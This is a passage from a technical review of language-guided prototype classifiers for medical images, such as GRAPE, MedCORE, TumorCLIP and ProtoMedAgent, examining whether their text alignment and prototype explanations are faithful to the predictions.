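The loss reaches zero when all $M$ prototypes for a finding are identical, but the reason for having several was to represent different appearances. Active tuberculosis can appear as a cavity, a nodule or a hazy infiltrate, which look quite different, yet the loss pulls all 100 of its prototypes towards one point.

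The published measurements match this analysis. On TBX11K, Khanbayov and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.990 between prototypes for the same finding, or an angle of about 8 degrees. The formula then gives the average prototype a length of 0.995, which equals the reported mean cosine between prototypes and anchors. On NIH ChestX-ray14, a larger dataset with 14 findings, the mean cosine between prototypes for the same finding is 0.984. The formula gives 0.992 for the mean cosine between prototypes and anchors, which is also the reported value.

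| Dataset | Cosine between prototypes | Highest possible cosine to anchor | Reported cosine to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBX11K | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

Within the precision of these averages, the anchors lie at the center of their prototypes, and any set of independent sentences could have given the same result. A cosine of 0.995 therefore shows only that the prototypes are close together and that $W$ places the anchor at their center, not that a prototype matches its description.

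Khanbayov and colleagues attribute the lack of diversity among the prototypes to the alignment loss. The formula does favor less diverse prototypes, but the size of the effect is harder to judge because they do not report the same cosines for prototypes trained without text. The contrastive loss also draws images with the same finding together, so the prototypes may have been somewhat similar even without the alignment loss.

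The wording may still have influenced the prototypes. $W$ and the prototypes change together during training, and $W$ starts from values unrelated to the prototypes, so early on the anchors may pull the prototypes towards places that depend on the text. Training may also stop short of the minimum, particularly for similar descriptions. To make two embeddings of equal length and cosine $c$ perpendicular, $W$ has to stretch their difference $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1-c)}$ times as much as their sum. Using another encoder, Durugöl and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.55 between two different findings and 0.84 between a finding and its negation, which correspond to factors of 1.9 and 3.4. $W$ trains for only 20 passes through the data, with an optimiser that keeps its weights small, so it may not completely separate similar descriptions, and the prototypes of those findings could then end up closer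 together. The relative positions of the findings' prototypes are therefore a more promising place to look for the text's influence in GRAPE than the alignment loss.

Freezing $W$ would not by itself make the names more trustworthy. The anchors would be fixed and would depend on the wording, but the image projector could still learn to map images labelled "effusion" to the effusion sentence's anchor, wherever it was. The sentence can constrain the visual pattern only if something outside this training determines which images belong near which sentences. A vision-language model's own pair of encoders could do that if the system left both largely unchanged.

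The same freedom causes trouble when a clinician adds a finding by typing a new description. The new embedding can be split into a weighted sum of the known descriptions and a remainder. The known descriptions determine where $W$ maps the first part. The alignment loss sets no target for the remainder, so where $W$ maps it depends largely on the initial values of $W$ and on side effects of the optimiser. With only three or 14 known descriptions, the remainder can contain much of what distinguishes the new finding. The position of an unseen description is therefore only weakly determined. In a control experiment by Khanbayov and colleagues, starting a new finding from its text was not clearly better than starting from a random vector.

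### Criterion vectors in MedCORE

*MedCORE* presents a system for skin photographs, breast ultrasound and images of the retina. The system attaches the text to vectors for diagnostic criteria, without any labels for the criteria. For skin lesions, the five criteria are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, dermoscopic structures and vascular patterns. For breast ultrasound, they are shape, margin, internal echo pattern, posterior acoustic features (how the tissue behind a mass appears) and orientation.

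An image first passes through BiomedCLIP's frozen image encoder, which turns it into a list $F$ of patch vectors. For each criterion $k$, the system has learned a query vector $q_k$, and it compares the query with every patch:

$$a_k = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_k F^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad r_k = a_k F$$

$D$ is the length of the vectors. The attention weights $a_k$ sum to one over the patches, and $r_k$ is the weighted average of the patch vectors. If the query for the border matches patches along the edge of a mole, those patches contribute most to $r_k$. The system can also show the weights to the user as a map.

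Next, the system combines $r_k$ with finer detail from the area around the map's peak. A graph attention layer then lets the five criteria influence one another and produces a criterion vector $\tilde{v}_k$ for each. For example, marked asymmetry can affect the border vector, so that vector may contain information from patches that the border map does not highlight.

Each criterion has one short description, and BiomedCLIP's frozen text encoder gives its embedding $t_k$. For the border of a skin lesion, the description is the phrase quoted earlier about an irregular, asymmetric border with notching. The alignment loss is

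$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VL}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\tilde{v}_k \cdot t_k / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tilde{v}_k \cdot t_j / \tau}}$$

This loss resembles the contrastive loss used to train CLIP, which matches an image to its own caption among captions that belong to other images. Here, however, the alternatives to $t_k$ are the descriptions of the other four criteria, and $t_k$ is the correct answer for every image.

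As printed, the formula pulls the border vector of every lesion towards "irregular, asymmetric border with notching", including that of a round mole with a perfectly smooth edge. For illustration, let $\tau$ be 0.1, and suppose the border vector of a ragged melanoma has a product of 0.6 with the border description and 0.2 with each of the other four. The softmax gives the border description a probability of 0.93, and the loss for this criterion is 0.07. Now suppose the system correctly represents the smooth mole's border as not irregular, so that its vector has a product of 0.2 with all five descriptions. The descriptions are then equally likely, and the loss rises to $\log 5$, or 1.61. Training would reduce this loss by moving the smooth border's vector towards the description of an irregular border.

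The system can learn from the loss which criterion a vector stands for, but not whether the sign in the description is present. A neutral phrase such as "the border of the lesion" would serve the same purpose and be less misleading in an explanation.

The text of *MedCORE* describes the loss as symmetric and computed over a batch of images, but the printed formula does not show this, so the code may differ from the formula. Comparing more images would not help if the descriptions remain fixed, because every image in the batch would have the same border description and the loss would provide no way to tell which image it fits best.

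The loss also only weakly constrains where the system looks. The training images have no labels showing where the borders are or whether they are irregular, so the "border" query acquires its meaning only through training. The alignment loss only requires that the five vectors differ from one another in a consistent way. If the border query focused on the centre of the lesion and the colour query on the edge, the trainable layers between the patches and the criterion vectors could still learn to match each vector to its assigned description. BiomedCLIP's earlier training may make it easier for each query to learn the appropriate region, because its image and text encoders already share a space. But that training matched whole figures with captions, so it helps only indirectly with single patches. *MedCORE* lists expert annotations of the criteria as future work, and those would provide a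 direct check.

### How MedCORE's prototypes inherit the text

MedCORE's prototypes do not appear in its alignment loss. The system keeps one prototype $p_{k,c}$ for each combination of criterion $k$ and disease class $c$, which makes 35 for the seven classes of skin lesion. Each is a running average of the criterion vectors from training images of that class. A second loss then makes the criterion vectors easier to tell apart by disease:

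$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\cos(\tilde{v}_k,\, p_{k,y})/\tau_p}}{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(\tilde{v}_k,\, p_{k,c})/\tau_p}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class. For a melanoma, this loss is small when the border vector is closer to the melanoma border prototype than to the border prototypes of the other six classes, including nevus. The training objective adds the alignment loss and the prototype loss, each weighted by 0.1, to the ordinary classification loss.

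Each prototype is an average of vectors that the alignment loss has drawn towards a phrase. All seven border prototypes share the phrase "irregular, asymmetric border", so even the one for ordinary moles is drawn towards it. The difference between that prototype and the melanoma one comes from the disease labels.

Training can reduce both losses because they can depend on different directions in the space. The alignment loss depends only on the dot products of $\tilde{v}_k$ with five text embeddings, so any movement at right angles to all five leaves it unchanged. The prototype loss can separate melanoma from nevus along those directions. This may be good for accuracy, but the visual differences that distinguish the diseases can then lie in directions that the text does not influence. If an explanation pairs a melanoma's high border similarity with the phrase "irregular, asymmetric border",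 the phrase is a reasonable guess because melanomas often have irregular borders, but training with the alignment loss does not test whether it fits.

Harmanani and colleagues avoid the problem of fixed descriptions in their breast ultrasound classifier, which has no prototypes. They pair each training image with its own report, so a mass with a smooth margin and one with a spiky margin have different texts. A contrastive loss like CLIP's then compares the right report with reports for other images. If two images differ mainly in their margins, the model can match them to the right reports only by representing the margin. The full objective adds a loss for the diagnosis and another for the labelled BI-RADS terms, so the model also learns directly from labels of which signs are present. This links words to images much more strongly than a fixed descriptor can, but it requires expert labels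 for every training image. The report also describes the image as a whole, so the contrastive loss does not indicate which part shows the spiky margin.

### Matching regions instead of vectors

A description can also guide a prototype by indicating where in the image to look. *PRISM* (2026) introduces a classifier that does this for natural images. As in ProtoPNet, each class has its own part prototypes. A separate step, based on information theory, finds the image regions most relevant to a text description. Training then encourages each prototype's similarity map to agree with those regions. The prototype does not have to lie near any text embedding.

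This avoids the problem in GRAPE and MedCORE that the target is the same for every image. A description of a red crown selects different patches when the bird faces left than when it faces right, and a prototype can match both maps only by following the crown. The target also depends on the wording, since a description of the feet would select other patches. However, the training works only if the text selects the right regions. If the vision-language model confused a finding with its surroundings, the prototype would learn the same error, and its map would still agree with the text's map.

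Matching a prototype to the region for a description does not determine which visual property the prototype responds to. A prototype that matches the map for "irregular border" may respond to the colour contrast at the edge of the lesion instead of its shape, since both occur in the same patches. The method also needs a way to handle descriptions that do not apply. If the attribution step always marks some region as the most relevant, it will mark one for "irregular border" even on a smooth mole, and the prototype will learn to respond there.

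PRISM also adds a compactness constraint, which encourages each prototype to respond to a small region that does not overlap with the others. This suits birds, whose beaks and wings are in different places. It would also suit some medical findings, such as an effusion and a nodule in different parts of the chest. But asymmetry and colour variation are properties of a whole skin lesion, and asymmetry may be visible in the same patches as border irregularity. Forcing the prototypes for these criteria apart could make the maps look cleaner but the explanations less accurate.

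*PRISM* reports better classification on benchmarks with many similar classes and describes the resulting explanations as faithful. But agreement with text-selected regions tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because a prototype can activate in the expected region without contributing much to the prediction. The method has not yet been shown to work on medical images, where signs of disease are often subtler than the parts of a bird.

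### Text embeddings as class references

In some systems, the "prototype" is the text embedding itself. *TumorCLIP* (Jia, Niu and colleagues, 2026) classifies brain MRI scans into six groups: glioma, meningioma, schwannoma, neurocytoma, other lesions and normal. For each group, it uses the frozen text encoder of the general-purpose CLIP to encode several prompts written in the style of a radiologist, then averages the embeddings into one "text prototype". Unlike a visual prototype, this vector doesn't come from an image pattern, so there is no crop to show the user.

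The system combines three kinds of evidence about a new scan. It measures the similarity between the scan's vector and each text prototype. It also finds the most similar training images in a stored collection and counts their classes as votes. An ordinary image classifier, DenseNet121, supplies a third set of class scores. One learned weight balances the text against the stored images, and another balances the combined result against DenseNet121's scores.

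TumorCLIP reached 98.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.6 per cent for DenseNet121 alone, and its recall for neurocytoma, a rare tumour, was 1.86 percentage points higher. Jia and colleagues attribute these gains to the radiological knowledge in the prompts. But the full system also uses the stored training images, which could produce gains of this size without any text. Comparing it with DenseNet121 alone cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the images. The right comparison would be a version with the stored images but no text prototypes.

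Even if the text accounts for the whole gain, it supports only a limited explanation. The system compares one vector for the entire scan with one averaged vector for each group of tumours, so a high score for "meningioma" does not show which of the signs in the prompts it found, or where. XCoOp's disease prompts have the same limitation. The similarity may also not reflect the meaning of the prompts, because DenseNet121 did not learn its image vectors together with CLIP's text encoder. The similarities become useful only after training adapts the image vectors to the text, and with only six fixed text vectors, training could probably also adapt them to six arbitrary ones.

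The systems differ in which vectors or maps they compare and in whether the text changes from one image to the next:

| System | Image side | Text side | Does the target depend on the image? | Where the link between name and image comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR (Huy and colleagues) | Prototypes for each finding | None | No text | Labels for findings |
| GRAPE (Khanbayov and colleagues) | Prototypes for each finding | One description per finding, through a learned matrix | No | Labels for findings |
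| *MedCORE* | Criterion vectors, which the prototypes average | One description per criterion | No | The alignment loss, with no labels for criteria |
| Ultrasound classifier (Harmanani and colleagues) | Vector of the whole image | The report for that image | Yes | Reports and labelled BI-RADS terms |
| *PRISM* | Similarity maps of the prototypes | Regions selected with a description | Yes | The regions that the text selects |
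| TumorCLIP (Jia and colleagues) | Vector of the whole scan | Averaged prompts for each class | No | Disease labels |

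## Whether the prototypes take part in the prediction

A prototype can have an accurate clinical name and still not be used to diagnose a new patient. Some systems compare every new image with their prototypes and compute the class scores from these comparisons. Others use prototypes only to train the network, and developers could delete them before using the system on patients.

Le and colleagues express this distinction with two formulas. Let $f$ be the encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of prototypes, $S$ the comparison between image and prototypes, and $g$ the task head. If the prototypes are active, the prediction is

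$$\hat{y} = g\big(S(f(x), \mathcal{P})\big)$$

If the prototypes are training-only, it is

$$\hat{y} = g\big(f(x)\big)$$

The second formula doesn't contain $\mathcal{P}$, so changing the prototypes after training can't affect the prediction. Le and colleagues classify such systems as offering no prototype-based explanation, because "we can only explain a prediction with the prototypes that actually produced it".

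Of the 22 classification studies they analysed in depth, 20 use their prototypes when making predictions. One of the two exceptions, Disease Prototype Learning, is language-guided. Its prototypes start as embeddings of clinical descriptions and help organise the features during training. At test time, the system drops them and classifies with the image encoder and a linear head.

### Deleting a prototype

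The simplest way to tell the two cases apart is to delete a prototype from the trained system and recompute the prediction. In the earlier melanoma example, deleting the border prototype leaves melanoma with a score of −0.31 and nevus with 0.62, so the melanoma probability falls from about 0.82 to 0.28 and the diagnosis changes. If the prototype had been used only during training, deleting it would not have changed the probability.

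Some systems are mixed. Le and colleagues note that some have a second path that bypasses the prototypes, such as a mammogram classifier that combines a prototype network with an ordinary one. Suppose the skin classifier also has an ordinary network as a second branch, which adds 3 points to this image's melanoma score.

| Role of the border prototype | Melanoma probability | After deleting the prototype |
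|---|---|---|
| Active, with no other path | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Active, with a second path that adds 3 points | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Training-only | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the mixed case, an explanation built from the prototypes would look the same as before, and its contributions would add up to the score of the prototype branch. But these contributions account for only 1.53 of the 4.53 points that separate melanoma from nevus. For such systems, Le and colleagues recommend turning off the whole prototype branch and measuring how much the prediction changes. It is best to record the probabilities as well as the diagnosis, because here the diagnosis remains melanoma even though the border prototype had some influence.

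### GRAPE's path from image to diagnosis

GRAPE's prototypes take part in the prediction. Its encoder and projector turn a chest X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, and GRAPE computes the cosine similarity between every vector and every prototype, with 100 prototypes per finding. Like ProtoPNet, it keeps the highest value for each prototype. This gives 300 scores for the three findings on TBX11K and 1,400 for the 14 findings on NIH ChestX-ray14. The task head receives only these scores, so the image affects the diagnosis only through its similarity to the prototypes.

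GRAPE uses the clinical descriptions only during training. When it classifies an image, it doesn't run the BioViL-T text encoder or use the text anchors. A description can affect a diagnosis only through its earlier influence on the positions of the prototypes.

### Linear and nonlinear task heads

CSR, the system that GRAPE extends, has a linear task head. It scores each class as a weighted sum of prototype scores, as in ProtoPNet, plus a constant for that class. In the version that Khanbayov and colleagues trained on TBX11K, the head has 300 weights and one constant for each of three classes, or 903 parameters in total. A user can see how much each prototype contributes to each finding and add up the contributions.

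Even with a linear head, each prototype's contribution can mislead if the prototypes are nearly identical, as they are after GRAPE's training with text. Suppose two prototypes for the same finding both score about 0.8 on every image. Weights of 1 and 1 give a total contribution of 1.6, and so do weights of 5 and −3. With the second pair, the explanation would show contributions of 4.0 and −2.4 for two patterns that look the same. The total for the finding is therefore more reliable than the contribution of either prototype.

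GRAPE replaces the linear head with one that has 43,587 parameters. The new head passes each finding's 100 scores through two nonlinear layers, normalises the results and combines them into class scores. The published layer sizes and parameter count imply that the normalisation covers all findings together. A change in one finding's scores can therefore alter the effect of the others, and no fixed weight connects a prototype to a class.

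The contributions no longer add up to the score if, for example, a nonlinear head gives melanoma 3 points when two prototypes both score above 0.3, and none otherwise. An image with scores of 0.82 and 0.31 gets the 3 points. Deleting either prototype removes all 3, so the two effects sum to 6, twice the score. Assigning 1.5 points to each prototype would be a convention chosen by whoever writes the explanation, because the head itself doesn't divide the points.

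Developers can still test GRAPE's prototypes by changing some scores and running the head again. The average score over the training images would be a safer replacement than zero, because GRAPE's scores are cosines and the head may never have received a zero in training. It would also make sense to replace all 100 scores for a finding at once, since near-identical prototypes can compensate for one another.

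In the GRAPE head that Khanbayov and colleagues evaluated, every prediction depends on prototype scores alone, but the head doesn't divide the result among specific prototypes. Their claim that GRAPE makes "every prediction traceable to a specific visual concept and prototype" is therefore too strong for this head. They also warn that explanations which look clinically plausible may not be faithful to the model's decisions.

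The nonlinear head does improve classification on one of the two datasets. Khanbayov and colleagues compared three heads on the same frozen prototypes, one of them an ordinary two-layer network without a graph:

| Task head | Macro-F1 on TBX11K (one run) | Macro-F1 on NIH ChestX-ray14 (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.798 | 0.590 |
| Ordinary two-layer network | 0.865 | 0.585 |
| GRAPE's graph-style head | 0.896 | 0.605 |

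Using a linear head instead of GRAPE's would make the contributions add up, but it would lower macro-F1 by almost 10 points on TBX11K, although this figure comes from a single run. On NIH ChestX-ray14 the drop would be about 1.5 points, and the linear head did slightly better than GRAPE's in one of the five runs, so the case for using it is much stronger there.

### The graph that drops out of the calculation

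The designers of GRAPE meant its head to use the fact that some findings tend to occur together. From the training labels, they built a graph whose edges link such findings. In a standard graph attention layer, each finding $k$ collects information from its neighbours:

$$h_k' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_{kj}\, W h_j\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ holds the values for finding $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the attention weights $\alpha_{kj}$ sum to one over the neighbours. Khanbayov and colleagues disclose that the head they evaluated works differently, because each finding collects only its own values. The formula then becomes

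$$h_k' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_{kj}\, W h_k\Big) = \sigma(W h_k)$$

The attention weights cancel out, so the trained head's output doesn't depend on the graph, as long as every finding keeps at least one incoming edge. The graph can affect training only through dropout, which randomly switches off some attention weights.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Replacing a trained system's graph with one built from a different mix of diseases added 12 edges and removed 2, but macro-F1 stayed at 0.6002. The better results on TBX11K therefore cannot come from clinical knowledge about which findings occur together. Findings can still influence each other in the final normalisation, but an explanation that showed the graph as part of GRAPE's reasoning would be wrong.

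### TumorCLIP's three sources of evidence

TumorCLIP, the brain MRI classifier, is a mixed case. Unlike GRAPE, it uses text when it classifies a new scan. The three kinds of evidence described earlier combine as follows:

$$s_{\text{tip},k} = (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{text},k} + \alpha\, s_{\text{cache},k}$$

$$s_{\text{fused},k} = (1-w)\, s_{\text{dense},k} + w\, s_{\text{tip},k}$$

For class $k$, $s_{\text{text},k}$ is the cosine similarity to the text prototype, $s_{\text{cache},k}$ is the class's share of the stored images' votes, and $s_{\text{dense},k}$ is DenseNet121's score. The text score has a weight of $w(1-\alpha)$ in the final result. Jia and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a fixed setting that they tuned, while training determines $w$. They report neither value.

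How much the text matters depends on the ranges of the scores as well as their weights. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the text scores of two classes can differ by at most 2, while DenseNet121's class scores have no such limit. Suppose $\alpha$ and $w$ are both 0.5. Under the published formulas, a text score 0.2 higher for meningioma than for glioma raises meningioma's final score by 0.05 relative to glioma's. A DenseNet121 score 4 points higher for glioma raises glioma's final score by 2 points relative to meningioma's. In this example, the text could change the diagnosis only if the other two sources left the classes almost tied.

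Jia and colleagues argue that the text prototypes "anchor model predictions in human-interpretable semantics". The formulas show that the text can influence a prediction, but not how often it does. To show that it often does, Jia and colleagues could report the two weights and count how many diagnoses change when they remove the text score. The system can also run on the text scores alone, but the paper gives no accuracy for that mode.

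### MedCORE's criteria and training-only prototypes

The class scores in *MedCORE* come from the criterion vectors $\tilde{v}_k$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, W_{\text{cls}}\, \tilde{v}_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-u_k}}{\sum_{i} e^{-u_i}}$$

$W_{\text{cls}}$ is a matrix that turns a criterion vector into class scores, and $u_k$ is the system's estimate of how uncertain the evidence for criterion $k$ is. Criteria with more uncertain evidence receive less weight. The prototypes are used only in the prototype loss, not in this calculation, so deleting all 35 skin-lesion prototypes from the trained system would not change any diagnosis.

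The prototypes may still have been useful during training. When the developers trained MedCORE without them, its average macro-F1 over three datasets fell from 87.0 to 85.9 per cent. This ablation measures how the prototypes affected what the network learned, while the deletion test shows whether the trained network uses them. The drop of 1.1 points is only modest evidence that the prototypes helped, because it is small and *MedCORE* gives no spread across repeated runs.

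The survey describes a similar case, a method called MGCA for pretraining on chest X-rays and reports. MGCA learns 500 prototypes that draw together images and reports from different patients with the same condition, then discards them. According to Le and colleagues, adding these prototypes improved later performance in all nine settings that MGCA's developers tested. Prototypes can evidently organise a network's features in a way that lasts after they are discarded, so a developer who only wants better features has no reason to keep them.

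The other part of the defence is that MedCORE's explanations can rest on its clinical criteria. *MedCORE* takes this position, calling the prototypes a "discriminative memory" and organising its explanations around the criteria. The formula gives this considerable support, because each class score is a sum over criteria. If the border has a weight of 0.3 and $W_{\text{cls}}$ turns its vector into 3.0 for melanoma and −1.0 for nevus, the border contributes 0.9 to melanoma and −0.3 to nevus. A user can read off these contributions and add them up, as with a linear prototype head.

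MedCORE's contributions need careful interpretation, though. Its graph, unlike GRAPE's, passes information between nodes, so the "border" contribution may include evidence about asymmetry or colour. The weights also sum to one, so removing the border would increase the weights of the other four criteria, and the melanoma score would not simply fall by 0.9. And since no one labelled which criteria were hard to judge, a low weight on the border shows only that the network discounted it; a dermatologist might still find the border clear.

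The developers of a system like MedCORE can claim that prototypes improved its training if an ablation supports this, and they can explain a diagnosis by what each criterion contributed to it. They cannot claim that the system diagnosed melanoma because the border resembled the melanoma prototype. They could still compute and display that resemblance for a new image, but they should label it as a comparison made separately from the diagnosis.

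The nearest prototype and the class scores can disagree because the prototype loss and the classification loss are separate parts of the training objective. For example, a border vector may lie closest to the nevus prototype while $W_{\text{cls}}$ turns the same vector into evidence for melanoma. Before showing clinicians comparisons with prototypes, developers should measure how often the nearest prototype and the class scores agree on images the system has not seen.

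## Attaching descriptions to prototypes after training

A developer can also train a prototype classifier without text and describe its prototypes afterwards. The descriptions then cannot change the classifier's diagnoses, and the developer can correct a bad description without retraining anything.

A match found after training can also be better evidence than one that training produced. GRAPE's prototypes lie close to their text anchors because the alignment loss pushed them together. A match that training did not optimise could have failed, and the developer can leave a prototype unnamed when no phrase fits.

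The weakness of this approach is that the description has to come from pictures, because a separately trained text encoder does not share the classifier's vector space. A person or a second model describes an image that represents the prototype. The second model has no access to the classifier, so it may correctly describe a dark, irregular patch of skin when the prototype responds to the hairs that cross it.

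### Prototypes for polyps

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology evaluated prototype networks on a mammography dataset and a dataset of colorectal polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. After training, they linked prototypes to textual descriptions of the polyps. They also compared the prototypes with boxes physicians had drawn around relevant regions.

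Agreement was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and the mean was 0.25 ± 0.29. Two boxes of equal size with an IoU of 0.25 share 40 per cent of their area, but a crop that lies entirely inside a physician's box and fills a quarter of it also scores 0.25. Since prototypes often represent parts of a lesion, the mean alone does not show whether they missed the polyps or were just smaller than the boxes. The spread is larger than the mean, so the overlap was probably good in some cases and close to zero in many others.

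The researchers conclude that the prototypes visually correspond to clinically relevant regions, but they list spatial accuracy and the link to text as remaining challenges. Improving spatial accuracy would not fix the link to text. Endoscopists judge a polyp by features such as its surface, pits and blood vessels, which all lie inside the same box, so a prototype could overlap that box perfectly and still have the wrong description.

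### How ProtoMedAgent writes a report

*ProtoMedAgent* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues, 2026) turns the prototypes of an existing classifier into a full written report. The classifier, ProtoMedX, uses a DEXA scan of the lower spine (a low-dose X-ray that measures bone density) and 11 clinical risk factors to sort patients into normal, osteopenia (low bone density) and osteoporosis. The data cover 4,160 patients of Britain's National Health Service, a fifth of them held out for testing.

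ProtoMedX stays frozen throughout. For each patient, it outputs a class, an estimated T-score (bone density relative to healthy young adults) and a list of the closest prototypes with their voting weights. Each prototype corresponds to a whole training case, including its scan and clinical record, rather than an image patch.

The system prepares its descriptions of the prototypes in advance. The medical vision-language models RadFM and LLaVA-Med describe each prototype's scan in response to several prompts. Software groups similar answers and removes contradictions, leaving a cautious list of statements $A_j$, for instance that the lower vertebrae look denser than the upper ones. A fixed rule sorts the clinical variables into ranges, and a language model combines these with the statements into a reference card.

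A privacy filter hides a card if fewer than five records share its combination of characteristics, or if those records are too alike in a sensitive attribute. At the chosen setting, it hid 22 of 54 candidate cards. The hidden prototypes still contribute to the diagnosis, but the language model that writes the report has no access to them. A report can therefore omit a case that had a large share of the vote.

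When a new patient arrives, the same kind of models produce a list of statements $A(x)$ about the new scan. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, compares this list with the list for each visible prototype:

$$\text{shared} = A(x) \cap A_j, \qquad \text{patient only} = A(x) \setminus A_j, \qquad \text{prototype only} = A_j \setminus A(x)$$

The shared set contains the statements that apply to both scans, and the other two sets each contain the statements that apply to only one. The program also lists differences in the clinical variables.

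If the statements about the patient and the prototypes disagree too much, the system leaves image-based similarities out of the report. This stops the language model from generating an unsupported reason for a match, but it also hides useful information. When ProtoMedX rates two scans as similar and the statements about them conflict, either the vision-language models described a scan incorrectly or ProtoMedX matched something the statements leave out. An auditor would want to know how often these conflicts occur.

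Finally, one language model, the Scribe, writes the report, and another, the Critic, checks it for claims without a valid citation, values of the wrong type and conclusions that do not follow from the evidence. The Critic sends any errors it finds to the Scribe, which revises the report until the Critic finds no more or they reach the maximum number of rounds.

One of the published reports concerns an 88-year-old woman. ProtoMedX predicted osteopenia with 69.6 per cent confidence, although its estimated T-score of −0.8 was slightly on the normal side of the usual threshold of −1. The report supports the prediction by citing reduced density in the upper lumbar spine. It adds that probable degenerative change, among other things, may make the lower vertebrae look denser than they are.

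The observation about degenerative change came from the vision-language models. ProtoMedX made no such judgement, although a clinician would naturally read the observation as the classifier's reasoning. Something else in the scan may have shifted the prediction towards osteopenia. The report's mention of the woman's previous fracture has a firmer basis, because ProtoMedX receives the clinical record that includes it, but this does not show how much the fracture affected the result.

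### What comparison-set faithfulness measures

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues evaluate the reports with a score they call comparison-set faithfulness. Let $D$ be the set of true differences between the patient and a prototype according to the program's comparison, and let $\hat{D}$ be the set of differences that the report claims. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{D} \cap D|}{|\hat{D}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{D} \cap D|}{|D|}$$

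Suppose a denser lower spine and an overlying object appear in the statements for both scans, degenerative change appears only in those for the patient, and thinning of the upper vertebrae appears only in those for the prototype. The last two findings are the true differences. If the report lists degenerative change and the overlying object as the differences, precision is 50 per cent because one of its two claims is correct, and recall is 50 per cent because it includes one of the two true differences.

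The comparison included two other ways of writing reports from the same ProtoMedX outputs. In standard retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives the retrieved evidence and writes the report directly. The other baseline is a language model with additional training for the medical domain. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
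| Standard retrieval-augmented generation | 46.2 | 41.5 | 43.7 | 58.6 |
| Language model with medical training | 63.1 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 70.2 |
| ProtoMedAgent | 91.2 | 78.0 | 84.1 | 92.7 |

ProtoMedAgent's main result is a precision of 91.2 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for standard retrieval-augmented generation. This is good evidence that a language model writes more accurate comparisons when a program has already worked them out. The improvement is unsurprising, because ProtoMedAgent receives the same sets that the evaluation uses as its answer key, while the baselines have to infer them.

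Even with this advantage, about 9 per cent of the differences that the reports claim are wrong according to the answer key. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues prove that an accepted report cannot contain an unsupported comparison if the Critic rejects every report that has one. So either the Critic misses some errors in practice, or some reports reach the end of the loop without passing.

Precision also does not capture some mistakes that would matter to a clinician. The set $D$ combines signs found only in the patient with signs found only in the prototype, so a report that attributes a difference to the wrong scan still gets credit for it. The weighted accuracy penalises this mistake because it checks which of the three sets each item belongs to. But none of the four scores falls if a report contains an invented similarity based on a sign in neither list. This gap is awkward because Lopez Pellicer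 and colleagues designed the system partly to stop language models from fabricating similarities that justify a prediction.

The score measures how well a report agrees with the extracted statements, not whether those statements are true. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues acknowledge that their vision-language models may have "correlated visual blind spots", and asking the same model several times would not remove an error it makes every time. They also call controlled user studies a critical next step.

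The score also does not measure whether the statements describe what ProtoMedX used. If ProtoMedX chose its prototypes at random, the program would still compare the statements for each pair of scans, the Scribe would write up the result, and the evaluation would use a new answer key for each pair. Precision could remain at 91 per cent even though the prototypes were unrelated to the patient. "Faithfulness" here therefore has a much narrower meaning than in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns what produced the prediction.

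### Finding words by changing a prototype's score

A description is more closely connected to a prototype if it depends on the prototype's score. *Patronus* (Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli, 2025) provides a way to do this, although it generates images and does not classify them. It is a diffusion model, a network that creates an image by removing noise step by step. An encoder like ProtoPNet's compares an image with the prototypes, usually 100 of them, and the resulting scores guide the removal of noise. The model learns its prototypes without text or class labels.

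To see what a prototype represents, Weng and colleagues raise its score for a real image to a plausible maximum, leave the other scores unchanged, and generate a new image from the altered scores. If the starting noise is the same, the two images should differ mainly in whatever that score controls. As a check, they fed the new images back into the encoder. The chosen prototype's score rose by about 0.35 on average, while the other scores hardly changed. The two exceptions were prototypes whose pictures showed little recognisable content.

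These pairs of images can be used to test how well the prototypes match language. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Weng and colleagues used BLIP, a general-purpose captioning model, to describe 672 images before and after the change, and counted which words became more frequent. For a prototype they had interpreted as curly hair, "curly" appeared 409 more times, "hair" 307 more times and "long" 66 more times.

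When a captioning model describes single pictures, a word can seem to fit a prototype only because it is common across the dataset. For example, the model may write "woman" for most of the pictures that represent a prototype, but also for most other pictures. The Patronus test avoids this problem by counting changes, so a word that is equally common before and after the change cancels out.

The test failed for a prototype that the team had interpreted as heavy eye make-up, because the captions gained only words related to gender. Weng and colleagues attribute this to BLIP's vocabulary, which is plausible, but the images may also have changed in more than one way. In a related experiment, strengthening an eye make-up prototype also produced rosy cheeks, and suppressing it produced eyeglasses. "Heavy eye make-up" is then an incomplete name, even if it describes the crop well.

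The team left some prototypes unnamed because they saw no clear meaning in them, and they see this as a sign that language cannot capture every visual pattern. But some of those prototypes may have learned little. Weng and colleagues deliberately kept text out of the design for two further reasons. Radiology reports may omit things visible in an image, such as medical devices, so a model trained on them may not learn what those things look like. Reports can also be more detailed for some demographic groups than for others, and a model could learn that difference.

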